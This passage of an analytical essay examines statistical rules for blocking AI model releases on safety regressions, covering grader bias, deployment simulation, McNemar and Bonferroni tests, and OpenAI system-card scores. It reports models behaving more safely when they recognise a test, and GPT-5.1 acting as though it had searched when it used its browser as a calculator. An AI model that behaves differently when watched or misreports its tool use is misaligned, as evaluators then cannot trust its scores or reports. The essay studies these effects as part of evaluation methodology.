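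The comparison is biased when the grader's error rates depend on how a model writes. The grader might wrongly mark 1% of the baseline's safe answers as unsafe but 3% of the candidate's, perhaps because the candidate discusses a danger before declining to help. If so, the candidate in the running example loses 1.9 points relative to the baseline without being any less safe. *Reliable to Expressive*, by Lim, Choi and Kim, cites findings that changes of style alone can move a safety grader's false-negative rate, the share of unsafe answers it misses, by up to 24 percentage points. That shifts the score by at most 1.2 points when 5% of answers are unsafe, but by up to 12 points on a hard test where half are.

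Repeating the grading won't expose a bias that is the same every time. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) warns that a language model can grade consistently while favouring answers from its own model family. If a developer compares two models using a grader from the same family as one of them, the result could be stable but wrong.

*SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, is the closest study to a real release decision. For each of 10 model pairs, they compared an earlier version with its update on a fixed set of safety prompts. They repeated the comparison under 12 grading policies, each using a single judge, and applied an exact statistical test to the paired verdicts to decide whether to block the update. The test blocked the update in 56 of the 120 combinations of pair and policy. Depending on the pair, between none and 11 of the 12 policies led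 to a block.

The judges split on at least six of the ten pairs, so the same update would be released under one grading policy and blocked under another. The range alone doesn't show this, because some updates may really have been worse than others. But if the judges had all agreed on a pair, it would have had either no blocks or 12. No pair had 12, so the judges split on every pair that had any blocks. There were at least six such pairs, because five pairs with at most 11 blocks each could account for only 55 of the 56 blocks.

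The choice of statistical test hardly mattered, since alternative paired tests agreed with the main one in 95 of 96 comparisons. To check the judges, Han and colleagues also had five people label 300 cases without knowing where they came from. The people agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.823 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Some judge policies were stable but uninformative. For instance, a judge that called nearly everything safe would produce very steady results and never block anything.

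Labeling mistakes also appear in developers' reports, such as the mislabeled translation requests in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that automated judges make errors even when confident. It concluded that no automated judge should be the sole arbiter of a consequential decision, and the decision to block or release a model is surely consequential.

### When the model recognises a test

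Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It often shows in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score overstates its safety in ordinary use. As with a grader's errors, the comparison between baseline and candidate is wrong only if the effect differs between them.

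*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) suggests how large this error could be. In its experiment, a model answered each of 52 prompts 500 times. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested in about 37% of the answers. It refused 63.3% of the time in those answers and 36.3% of the time in the rest. If the mention caused that whole gap, a successor that mentioned tests in only 10% of its answers would refuse 39% of the requests, compared with 46% for the original. The successor would appear seven points less safe, even if the two models behaved identically with real users.

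But the gap may have other causes. A blatantly dangerous request may make a model both suspect a test and refuse. Compliance also depends on what the model thinks is being tested. In the same experiments, on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the model complied 24 to 46 points more often when it thought the request was testing its abilities than when it thought the request was testing its limits.

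Experiments on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior have had mixed results. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), researchers have changed how often models comply with harmful requests by manipulating their internal representation of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about a test in the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. It also cites evidence that models can become safer because of what they learned about evaluations in training, without mentioning a test.

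Counting how often a model mentions being tested is therefore an incomplete measure of its awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six open-weight models. For every model, it distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that it was aware of being tested, and the two measures were barely correlated. The classifier may have partly detected differences in style between test prompts and real conversations, which a model could register without drawing any conclusion from them.

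Models that a developer might compare differ in their awareness of being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test much less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The trend seems to be the opposite among open-weight models. Bharadwaj describes work by the institute and the company Goodfire in which newer models mentioned tests more often, which inflated their measured safety.

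Even the direction of awareness's effect may vary between models. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, describes a test in which models were told that safety researchers would review their responses. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, and a large Qwen model became 22 points more likely to refuse them. If that result holds up, a developer can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score.

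### Testing on real conversations

Using a random sample of what people actually ask is a remedy both for tests that draw on past failures and for tests that look artificial. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. A grader then labeled the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. Once the new model was in public use, they applied the same grader to its real replies and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

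The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The team removed identifying information and left out business customers, developers' own applications and conversations with attached files. The study tracked 20 categories, 11 of them for disallowed or harmful content and the rest mainly for misaligned behaviour such as lying about tool use.

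Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts for nine of the content categories. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company uses these prompts for launch decisions. Three model updates gave 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

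Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were in extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the scores always tied. In two of those cases the real rate rose, though it stayed below five per 100,000 replies. Two other misses were in help with violent wrongdoing, where the test showed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 getting worse although their real rates had fallen by 44% and 36%. In the last, the test showed GPT-5.2 improving on disallowed sexual content although the real rate had risen by two-thirds.

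When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the advantage disappeared. The simulation was right in 8 of those 14 cases and the challenging prompts in 9, neither much better than chance. Small changes like these can still trigger a strict no-regression rule.

The published figures also show that the strict rule would have blocked GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 and passed GPT-5.2, whether it was applied to the challenging prompts or to the simulation's forecasts. In real use, GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on sexual content and violent wrongdoing, although the simulation had forecast an improvement in all nine categories. A test that is right more often in each category can still lead to the same decision about the whole model as a less accurate test.

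Real rates are also an imperfect standard, because they depend on what users ask and on adjustments that OpenAI makes after launch. The rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next.

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. The main one was that the simulation would predict rates more accurately than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The results did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average accuracy on the preregistered measure was no better (*p* = 0.66). Many rates had changed little, which makes the assumption of no change hard to improve on.

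The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat rate estimates derived from the challenging prompts. It did so in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). But the team calculated this result after it had seen the real rates and corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates. The correction made the simulation's lead smaller, and the team says that the result should not count as confirmatory. The team had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

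The team's findings were consistent with the third hypothesis, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear at a rate above about three per 100,000 replies. In an earlier update, GPT-5.1 had begun using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The team's automated audit of simulated replies would have caught this new behaviour before the launch.

The same behaviour later produced the largest error. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate had not changed from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues blame the test environment, which did not match the system that serves real users, and say they have since fixed a main source of the mismatch. The typical error was much smaller, with OpenAI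 giving a median factor of 1.5.

The simulated conversations were realistic. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those in every group of conventional tests. Explicit remarks about being tested for alignment appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of those in a set of tests for scheming. The comparison did not include the challenging prompts, but they also come from real conversations, so evaluation awareness probably isn't why they predicted worse. Selection is a more likely reason.

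Simulation does not remove the grader's bias. The study used the same graders for the forecasts and the real rates, so the forecasts could have looked accurate even if the graders missed half of all unsafe replies. The method also can't measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and its results are subject to the random error described in the last section. If two equally safe models each misbehave ten times per 100,000 replies, a simulation of 200,000 replies yields about 20 cases for each, and one model will often have several more than the other by chance. OpenAI has since used simulation in its safety report on GPT-5.6, but as a complement to targeted tests, which are still needed for rare and severe harms.

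### Finding and removing bias

The simplest defence against contamination is a set of new prompts that neither model could have seen. The developer has to run the baseline on them as well, because its old score came from other prompts. New prompts also become less reliable with repeated use. A team that tests fifty versions of a candidate on the same hidden set and keeps the best has fitted the model to the set without training on any of its prompts. BAITBENCH lists this route alongside ordinary leaks.

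Old prompts can still help diagnose bias. If the candidate trails the baseline by four points on the old prompts and ties with it on new ones, the old prompts probably favour the baseline. The difference between the two gaps estimates the bias, but it includes the random error of both tests. In the 80% example, with 300 old prompts and 300 new ones, its standard error is 3.3 points, which is too large to confirm a four-point bias. The developer would need about 1,600 of each for an 80% chance of detecting that bias at the usual 5% significance level. Basing the decision on the new prompts alone is usually better.

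The tester can avoid favoring either model by drawing prompts at random or by collecting the prompts that at least one model fails. In the running example, that collection is 8% of all prompts. Each model fails five-eighths of it, so they tie, which is correct because each fails 5% of prompts overall.

A grader's bias is easier to investigate, because the developer can save both models' answers and grade them again without generating new ones. One grader should label both sets in random order, without knowing which model wrote each answer. If a second grader reverses the result, the first verdict is weak evidence about the models. Han and colleagues' procedure requires the developer to declare the grading policy, and its outcome can be to release, block or escalate the decision. Re-grading also matters for comparisons with older scores. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's results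 because OpenAI's graders had changed since the model's launch.

People can then check the labels that determine the outcome. In the running example, the two verdicts differ on about 18 prompts per category, or 216 in all, which is fewer than the 300 cases that Han and colleagues' annotators read. Reviewing only those 216 prompts would miss many of the candidate's unsafe answers that the grader labeled safe, because they would be on prompts where both verdicts were "safe". The reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the prompts with two "safe" verdicts. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, the true share of mistakes could still be as high as 1%, and a one-percentage-point difference between models is more than enough to trigger a strict rule.

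## Does it help to block only on statistically significant losses?

Blocking only on statistically significant losses prevents many false blocks, but it also lets real losses through, especially when the test is small. The developer assumes that the candidate is no less safe than the baseline, and blocks it only if the p-value is low. The p-value is the probability that an equally safe candidate would do at least this badly by chance. By convention, a loss is significant if the p-value is 5% or less, though nothing about safety makes 5% the right threshold.

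### A test with coin tosses

For two models that answer the same prompts, the standard test is one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Kübler and colleagues use an exact version that looks only for losses:

1. Count the prompts where only the baseline's answer was safe. These are the flips against the candidate.
2. Count the prompts where only the candidate's answer was safe. These are the flips in its favour.
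3. Imagine tossing a fair coin once for every flip, and work out the probability of getting at least as many heads as there were flips against the candidate. That is the p-value, because a flip is equally likely to go either way if the models are equally safe.
4. Block the candidate if the p-value is 5% or less.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a small example. Two methods attempt the same 20 problems. They agree on 11, the first alone is right on eight, and the second alone is right on one. Suppose the first method is the baseline and the second is the candidate. The test treats the nine disagreements as fair coin tosses. Nine tosses have 512 equally likely outcomes. One has nine heads and nine have eight heads, so the p-value is 10/512, or about 2%, and the rule blocks the candidate.

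In the running example, each category has about 18 flips. If ten go against the candidate and eight go in its favour, the strict rule blocks it, but the new rule does not, because the p-value is 41%. A split of twelve against six also passes, with a p-value of 12%. The new rule blocks the candidate only once the split reaches thirteen against five, which has a p-value of 4.8% and lowers the candidate's score by eight prompts, or 2.7 percentage points.

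To run this test, the developer needs the result for each prompt, not just the two totals. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, warns that a test for separate samples would be "both invalid and less powerful" when the samples are the same. Similar totals can also hide a lopsided split among the prompts where the results differ. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared how often different kinds of pushback made a model change its answer. Two kinds had overall rates less than a percentage point apart, but among the questions where only one of them worked, one succeeded about three times as often as the other.

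### Testing compressed models

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon designed their method to check whether compressing a model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, has made it less accurate. This is a narrower problem than deciding whether to release a new model. They compared modified versions of Llama and Mistral models with the originals on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks of general ability, none of which was about safety.

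The first tests used four changes that in theory do no harm, such as rerunning the same model or moving it to different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the verdicts flipped, in nearly equal numbers each way. No p-value was below 0.56, so the method raised no false alarms.

The method also found real losses that the totals would have left in doubt. One modification to Llama 3.1 8B reduced its accuracy by 0.79 points, with 1,241 answers flipping from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. The p-value was about 0.002%. If the team had treated the two totals as results on separate sets of questions, the p-value would have been about 4%.

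Kübler and colleagues tried three ways of combining results from six benchmarks into one decision. The pooled test treats all the questions as a single benchmark. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most significant fall and uses simulated coin tosses to find how often chance alone would make the worst fall at least that significant. Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark and combines them. In their simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting a small loss on every benchmark, and the max-drop test was best at detecting a loss on just one. Fisher's method came between them in both cases.

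The smallest loss the team highlights is a drop of 0.29 points in a version of Llama 3.3 70B. The evidence for it is fairly weak. The pooled test gave a p-value of 2.5%, the max-drop test 4.6% and Fisher's method 7.6%. The team counts a loss as significant if any of the three is below 5%, which could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%. A threshold of 1.7% for each test would guarantee a rate of no more than 5%, but none of the three p-values is that low.

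The pooled test also lets gains on one metric offset losses on another, which is a problem for a safety rule. Another modified version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled p-value was 21%. But on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, 17 flips went against it and four went in its favour. Both the max-drop test and Fisher's method gave p-values of about 1.4%. If these benchmarks had been safety categories, the pooled test would have missed the kind of loss that a no-regression rule is supposed to catch.

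### Twelve tests at once

Suppose the developer in the running example tests each of the 12 categories separately at the 5% level. An equally safe candidate passes each test 95% of the time. If the tests are independent, it passes all 12 with probability 0.95¹², or 54%, so the rule still blocks it 46% of the time, down from 99.9% under the strict rule.

The exact test raises fewer false alarms than its 5% level allows, because its p-values move in steps. With 18 flips, for instance, no p-value between 4.8% and 12% is possible. The false alarm rate in each category averages about 3.2%, so the rule blocks an equally safe candidate about 32% of the time. The figures below assume a false alarm rate exactly equal to the stated level.

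The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A loss in any category then blocks a candidate only if its p-value is 0.42% or less. The rule blocks only about 5% of equally safe candidates, and the rate can't exceed 5% even if results are correlated across categories, because the correction doesn't require independent tests.

Spotify corrects its tests in this way when it decides whether to release changes to its app. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains that the company runs "deterioration tests" on every metric in an experiment, even those it hopes to improve, and recommends against release if any is significantly worse. Because a single false alarm can stop a release, each test must meet a stricter standard as the number of tests grows.

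But the correction also makes real losses harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues give an approximate formula for power, the probability that the test detects a real loss. If the true loss is δ, the flip probability is *p* and there are *n* prompts, then:

power = 1 − Φ(*z* − δ/√(*p*/*n*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is the number of standard errors by which the score must fall to count as significant. Without a correction, *z* is 1.64. If the candidate is truly two points less safe in one category, the loss is 1.41 standard errors, and the test detects it 41% of the time. With the correction, *z* rises to 2.64 and the test detects the same loss 11% of the time. To count as significant, at least 15 of 18 flips would then have to go against the candidate, a drop of four points.

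A two-point loss matters because it raises the share of unsafe answers in that category from 5% to 7%, yet the corrected rule would miss it almost nine times in ten. The rule also often misses small losses spread across many categories. If the candidate were one point less safe in all 12, the corrected rule would block it only 28% of the time, whereas a pooled test of all 3,600 prompts would block it 79% of the time. A developer could use both tests, with some allowance for the extra one.

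A Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms, but for safety metrics, missing a real regression is usually the more serious mistake. Spotify makes this point about its guardrail metrics, the ones that a change must not damage. To avoid missing regressions, a company that adds guardrails needs larger samples. If a developer adds metrics without adding prompts, the correction weakens every test. With 50 categories instead of 12, the chance of detecting a two-point loss in a given category would fall from 11% to about 5%.

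False alarms are more common when a test treats related prompts as independent. If a test treated the earlier set of 20 requests with 15 variants each as 300 independent prompts, it would give false alarms about 24% of the time in each category, and the uncorrected rule would block 96% of equally safe candidates. Counting several answers to one prompt as separate prompts causes the same kind of error.

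### Passing by testing less

The main problem with the rule is that failing to find a significant loss doesn't show that there is none. Suppose 12 flips go against the candidate and six go in its favour. The score has fallen by two points, which is the best estimate of the true loss. But the p-value is 12%, so the rule allows the release. The result fits a loss of almost five points about as well as it fits a small gain.

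*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, found no significant difference between two of its methods and noted that this "is not an equivalence claim". A release rule that blocks only on significant losses ignores that distinction, because it treats "no significant loss" the same as "no loss". The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever thinks that safety has declined, while the developer controls how much evidence there is.

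A developer who tests less is more likely to pass. The table uses the same formula to show the chance of detecting a true two-point loss in one category.

| Prompts per category | Power at the 5% level | Power with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 3% |
| 300 | 41% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 48% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 97% |

With very small tests, the rule can hardly block anything. Four flips are never enough to block a candidate, because even if all four go against it, the p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%. If the developer used 24 prompts per category, as in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, a flip probability of 6% would produce four flips or fewer about 99% of the time. If there are no flips, Kübler and colleagues' procedure returns a result of no evidence of a loss.

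Small tests also make the strict rule easier to pass, but only slightly, and a candidate that was less safe in every category would still struggle. Blocking only on significant losses creates a much stronger incentive to use small tests, and this helps less safe models pass. Other sources of noise have the same effect. If an erratic grader doubled the flip probability to 12%, the chance of detecting a true two-point loss with 300 prompts would fall from 41% to 26%.

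At the other extreme, a developer who tests thoroughly may have to block a model over a tiny loss. With 100,000 prompts per category, the test would detect a loss of 0.2 points 83% of the time. The rule doesn't specify how large a loss must be to matter, so which losses block a model depends on the number of prompts tested.

Public safety tests are often too small to show that a real loss is statistically significant. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the statistical power of eight tests to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time. Power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%, and was 22.6% for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. Kaur assumed separate samples, so using the same prompts for both models would reduce that number.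 Common harms are easier to compare, and at a harm rate of 8%, four of the eight tests had adequate power.

### When a pass is informative

The test is useful if it is large enough and the developer states its power. With 1,000 prompts, a candidate with a two-point loss in a category passes in that category 17% of the time and an equally safe one passes 95% of the time, so a pass is more than five times as likely if there is no loss. With 100 prompts, the rates are 80% and 95%, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. For 80% power to detect a two-point loss, the developer would need about 930 prompts per category without a correction and about 1,820 with one.

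A release policy can require enough statistical power that a developer can't pass just by running a tiny test. Kaur proposes that developers choose in advance the smallest effect their test should detect, and report it along with the test's power to detect it. Airbnb has a similar system for changes to its website. According to InfoQ (2021), it checks for statistically significant negative effects, checks power, and limits how far a metric may fall.

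Larger tests take more compute, so Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping prompts whose results are unlikely to flip, since only flips count in the test. They ran the original Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with some randomness in its answers. The verdict stayed the same across all ten runs for 5,604 questions. Removing these would have cut the test almost in half while keeping 86% of the flips in one comparison and 89% in another.

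This shortcut is risky for safety tests because a candidate may answer unsafely on prompts that the baseline always answers safely. In the first comparison, 356 of the 2,472 flips were on questions where the original model's verdict had never changed. A developer who dropped such prompts could miss a new kind of failure, so it would be safer to keep a random sample of them.

Blocking only on statistically significant losses makes most sense for changes that the developer has good reason to think are harmless, such as new server software. Most of those changes are harmless, and demanding fresh proof of safety for each would be expensive. Kübler and colleagues had this kind of change in mind, and even they caution that a model that barely passes may be slightly worse. The rule makes less sense for a newly trained model, whose behaviour may have changed in many ways.

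Developers can also be wrong about which changes are harmless. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied models that process each piece of text with only a few of their many "expert" subnetworks. Operators can speed these models up by using fewer experts, and normally check only whether accuracy falls. The researchers kept about two-thirds of the usual experts and tested nine models on 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak that told them not to refuse. Three models became significantly more likely to comply, by 18.4, 9.5 and 6.6 points, although accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points.

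That study used the exact McNemar test with a Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's that is usually more powerful. Rerunning an unmodified model shifted the compliance rate by up to 2.75 points, so some test of significance is necessary. But significance also depended on the labels. For the model with the 6.6-point rise, human reviewers found a rise of only 2.5 points, with a p-value of 8.8%. When they counted partial compliance as harmful, the rise was 4.7 points and the p-value was 0.7%.

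### Choosing the threshold

For a fixed number of prompts, a developer can reduce false blocks only by accepting more false passes. The table shows this trade-off for the running example, which has 12 independent categories with 300 prompts each.

| Level for each category | Drop needed to block | Equally safe candidate blocked | Power against a two-point loss in one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule (any drop) | 0.3 points | 99.9% | 90% |
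| 20% | 1.2 points | 93% | 72% |
| 5% | 2.3 points | 46% | 41% |
| 1% | 3.3 points | 11% | 18% |
| 0.42% (Bonferroni) | 3.7 points | 5% | 11% |

No row is good on both counts. Only a larger test or less noise can improve one figure without making the other worse.

Which row is best depends on how harmful each of the two errors is. Kaur gives a standard rule that a model should be released only if the probability that it is unsafe, times the harm of releasing an unsafe model, is no greater than the probability that it is safe, times the harm of an unnecessary delay. For example, in a single category with 300 prompts, the candidate might be either equally safe or two points less safe, with equal probability. If the two errors are equally harmful, the developer should block when the score falls by more than one point, halfway between the two possibilities.

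A rule that uses the 5% significance level blocks a candidate only if the metric drops by at least 2.3 points. That threshold is right only if a false block is almost four times as bad as a false pass, which is an odd judgment for a company that says safety comes first. The strict rule's threshold of zero is right if a false pass is about 2.7 times as bad as a false block. The 5% level is easier to justify when a loss is unlikely to begin with. If there is only a 10% chance that the candidate is less safe, the 5% level is right when a false pass is about 2.4 times as bad as a false block.

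If a false pass is a hundred times as bad as a false block and the two possibilities are equally likely, the developer should release the candidate only if it scores at least 3.6 points higher than the baseline. At that ratio, the developer would need positive evidence that safety has not dropped, rather than just a test that found no loss.

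## How do AI developers' safety reports treat falling scores?

Developers often release models whose safety scores have fallen, and they usually disclose it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish safety reports called system cards with their major releases. In their 2026 cards, the companies report many falling scores. They attribute some of the falls to chance and some to faulty grading, and accept others as real but tolerable. A strict no-regression rule would have blocked these releases, but the companies don't say in the cards what rule they follow instead.

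### GPT-5.5: six falls in nine categories

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) compared the new model with GPT-5.4 on the company's challenging prompts. The score fell in six of nine categories. The table also shows scores from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which compared GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship, with GPT-5.5.

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol |
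|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 97.1% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate | 94.3% | 86.8% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Harassment | 79.0% | 82.2% | merged with hate | merged with hate |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 95.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Violence (later "gore") | 83.1% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 92.5% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
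| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 performed on par with GPT-5.4 and added that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant". It didn't name the significance test, the threshold or the exceptions. Scores fell in six categories, so "most" is consistent with up to two significant falls.

GPT-5.5's scores for hate and extremism each fell by 7.5 points. OpenAI traced the fall in the hate score to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies permit these translations, but the test had counted them as unsafe. OpenAI left the hate score in the table with a note. It did not explain the fall in the extremism score.

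Checking a suspicious score is sensible, but checking only the scores that fell creates a bias. In the running example, nine flips go against the candidate and nine go in its favour. Suppose three of each are grading errors. If the developer reviews only the flips against the candidate, it removes the three errors that hurt the candidate and leaves the three that helped it. The candidate then appears one percentage point safer than the baseline, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI did not say whether it had also examined the categories where GPT-5.5's score rose.

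GPT-5.5 also scored lower on all four image tests in the card, which OpenAI described as minor regressions that were not statistically significant. It scored lower on all three tests that simulate long conversations with distressed or dependent users, including a four-point fall on self-harm. Its resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads) fell from 99.8% to 96.3%. OpenAI published the conversation and prompt injection results without comment.

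Of the 23 safety scores in the card's tables, excluding those from the health benchmark, 15 fell, six rose and two stayed the same. If the models were equally safe and the scores were independent, the chance of at least 15 falls among the 21 changes would be about 4%. Leaving out the explained fall in the hate score raises that chance to about 6%. The scores aren't independent, so this is weak evidence, but testing each score separately would miss the pattern.

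### The missing prompt counts

Whether a fall from 100% to 92.5% is statistically significant depends on the number of prompts. If both models answered the same 40 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed three that GPT-5.4 passed. A two-sided McNemar's test then gives a p-value of 0.25, which is the chance that three coin tosses come up all heads or all tails. If they answered the same 80 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed six that GPT-5.4 passed, and the p-value is 0.03.

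OpenAI's tables for the challenging prompts don't give the number of prompts, but the scores limit what it could be. The extremism scores in the two cards are 100%, 92.5%, 96.2% and 98.1%, the last from two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. If OpenAI used the same prompts both times and scored one answer to each, the smallest test that fits all four scores has 53 prompts. GPT-5.5 would then have failed four, for a p-value of 0.125. The next possible size is 106 prompts, with eight failures and a p-value of 0.008. Because the scores fit either size, a reader can't tell whether the fall was significant.

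If the test did have 53 prompts, it could detect only very large drops in score. GPT-5.5's fall from a perfect score would have been significant at the two-sided 5% level only if the model had failed at least six prompts, scoring below 89%.

The number of prompts alone isn't always enough to tell whether a fall in score is statistically significant. The scores for gore fit a test of 65 prompts, on which GPT-5.5 passed 52 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46. If Sol failed six prompts that GPT-5.5 passed and passed none that GPT-5.5 failed, the p-value is 0.03. If those counts were twelve and six, it is 0.24. For an outsider to check the claim, a developer would have to publish both counts, or at least the p-value, but wouldn't have to release any of the prompts.

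OpenAI has given more detail for some other tests. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it published 95% confidence intervals for the fixed jailbreak tests. It also reported that an outside prompt-injection benchmark contained 1,810 attacks and that a simulation of its staff's coding work covered more than 54,000 tasks. But when Astra's score fell on hateful requests that included images, OpenAI wrote only that the regression was "not statistically significant".

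### The baseline moves too

Seven categories in the table are comparable across the two cards, since the merger affected only hate and harassment. Between April and July, GPT-5.5's score fell in five of them, rose in one and stayed the same in one. Its self-harm score fell by 4.2 points and its gore score by 4.6. Under a strict no-regression rule, the July version of GPT-5.5 would have failed against the April version.

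Several things could have caused this. OpenAI updates its models after launch and says comparison scores come from recent versions. It also warns that policies, graders and test sets change, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. Chance could also explain a fall of 4.6 points on a test of 65 prompts, since that is a difference of only three prompts.

The change of baseline affects whether the next model appears to have regressed. GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.5% on self-harm is lower than GPT-5.5's April score but higher than its July score. On violent wrongdoing, Sol scored 4.5 points below GPT-5.5's April score and 0.6 points below its July score. OpenAI was right to compare the models within one card, but anyone auditing a no-regression rule needs to know which version of the baseline the developer used and when it ran the test.

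OpenAI does not seem to have rerun every older model for the July card. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match those in the April card to three decimal places in all eight remaining categories. They match even in the hate category, to which OpenAI had by then added the harassment prompts. GPT-5.4 had scored only 79.0% on those prompts, so the July table probably compares GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 on different sets of hate prompts.

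A fall can also disappear in a later report. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on the prompt injection test in April but 100% in the July card. By September, OpenAI had retired the test because recent models were scoring too close to the maximum for it to be informative.

OpenAI has also changed which other tests it reports. The GPT-5.5 card dropped two image tests because text tests covered the same harms. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed a deception test named Blocker Deception where the main part of the Astra card had one named Coding Deception. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month for GPT-6.1 Terra, included a new mental health benchmark. Replacing tests that are no longer useful is good practice, but it means that "no regression on any metric" can only apply to the metrics kept from one release to the next, and the developer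 chooses which to keep.

### Falls that OpenAI accepted as real

Not every fall in scores is due to chance or faulty grading. OpenAI has several times released a new model while acknowledging that it was worse in some respect.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated deployment on past conversations, a method that predicts large changes fairly well but small ones poorly. It compared the rates of disallowed content using Fisher's exact test, which is designed for two separate samples, with a two-sided significance threshold of 10% and no correction for testing several categories. Only two changes were significant. Violations involving sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and poor responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI called the relative increase in sexual content notable, but said that the absolute rate was low, that the model met its "safety bar" and that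 the result did not materially change the overall risk.

This is more informative than most of OpenAI's remarks about significance because it gives the test and the threshold. The threshold is also fairly cautious. A two-sided test at 10% allows a 5% chance of falsely flagging a rise in each category. Williams and colleagues' study of the method had 11 content categories. With that many independent categories, an equally safe model would show at least one significant rise up to 43% of the time. OpenAI could have used this to dismiss the rise as a likely false alarm. Instead, it relied on the low absolute rate. That argument is about how much harm matters, and it would hold even if the rise were certain.

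The test still can't show that the other categories were unchanged. A rise from 0.05% to 0.07% becomes significant with roughly 90,000 replies from each model, or about 45 violations against 63. Harassment was much rarer, with a forecast of 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies. If GPT-5.5 had eight violations in 90,000 replies, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed 18 for the rise to be significant, so the harassment rate could have doubled without the test detecting it. Fisher's test also ignores any pairing between the two models' replies, which can make it less sensitive.

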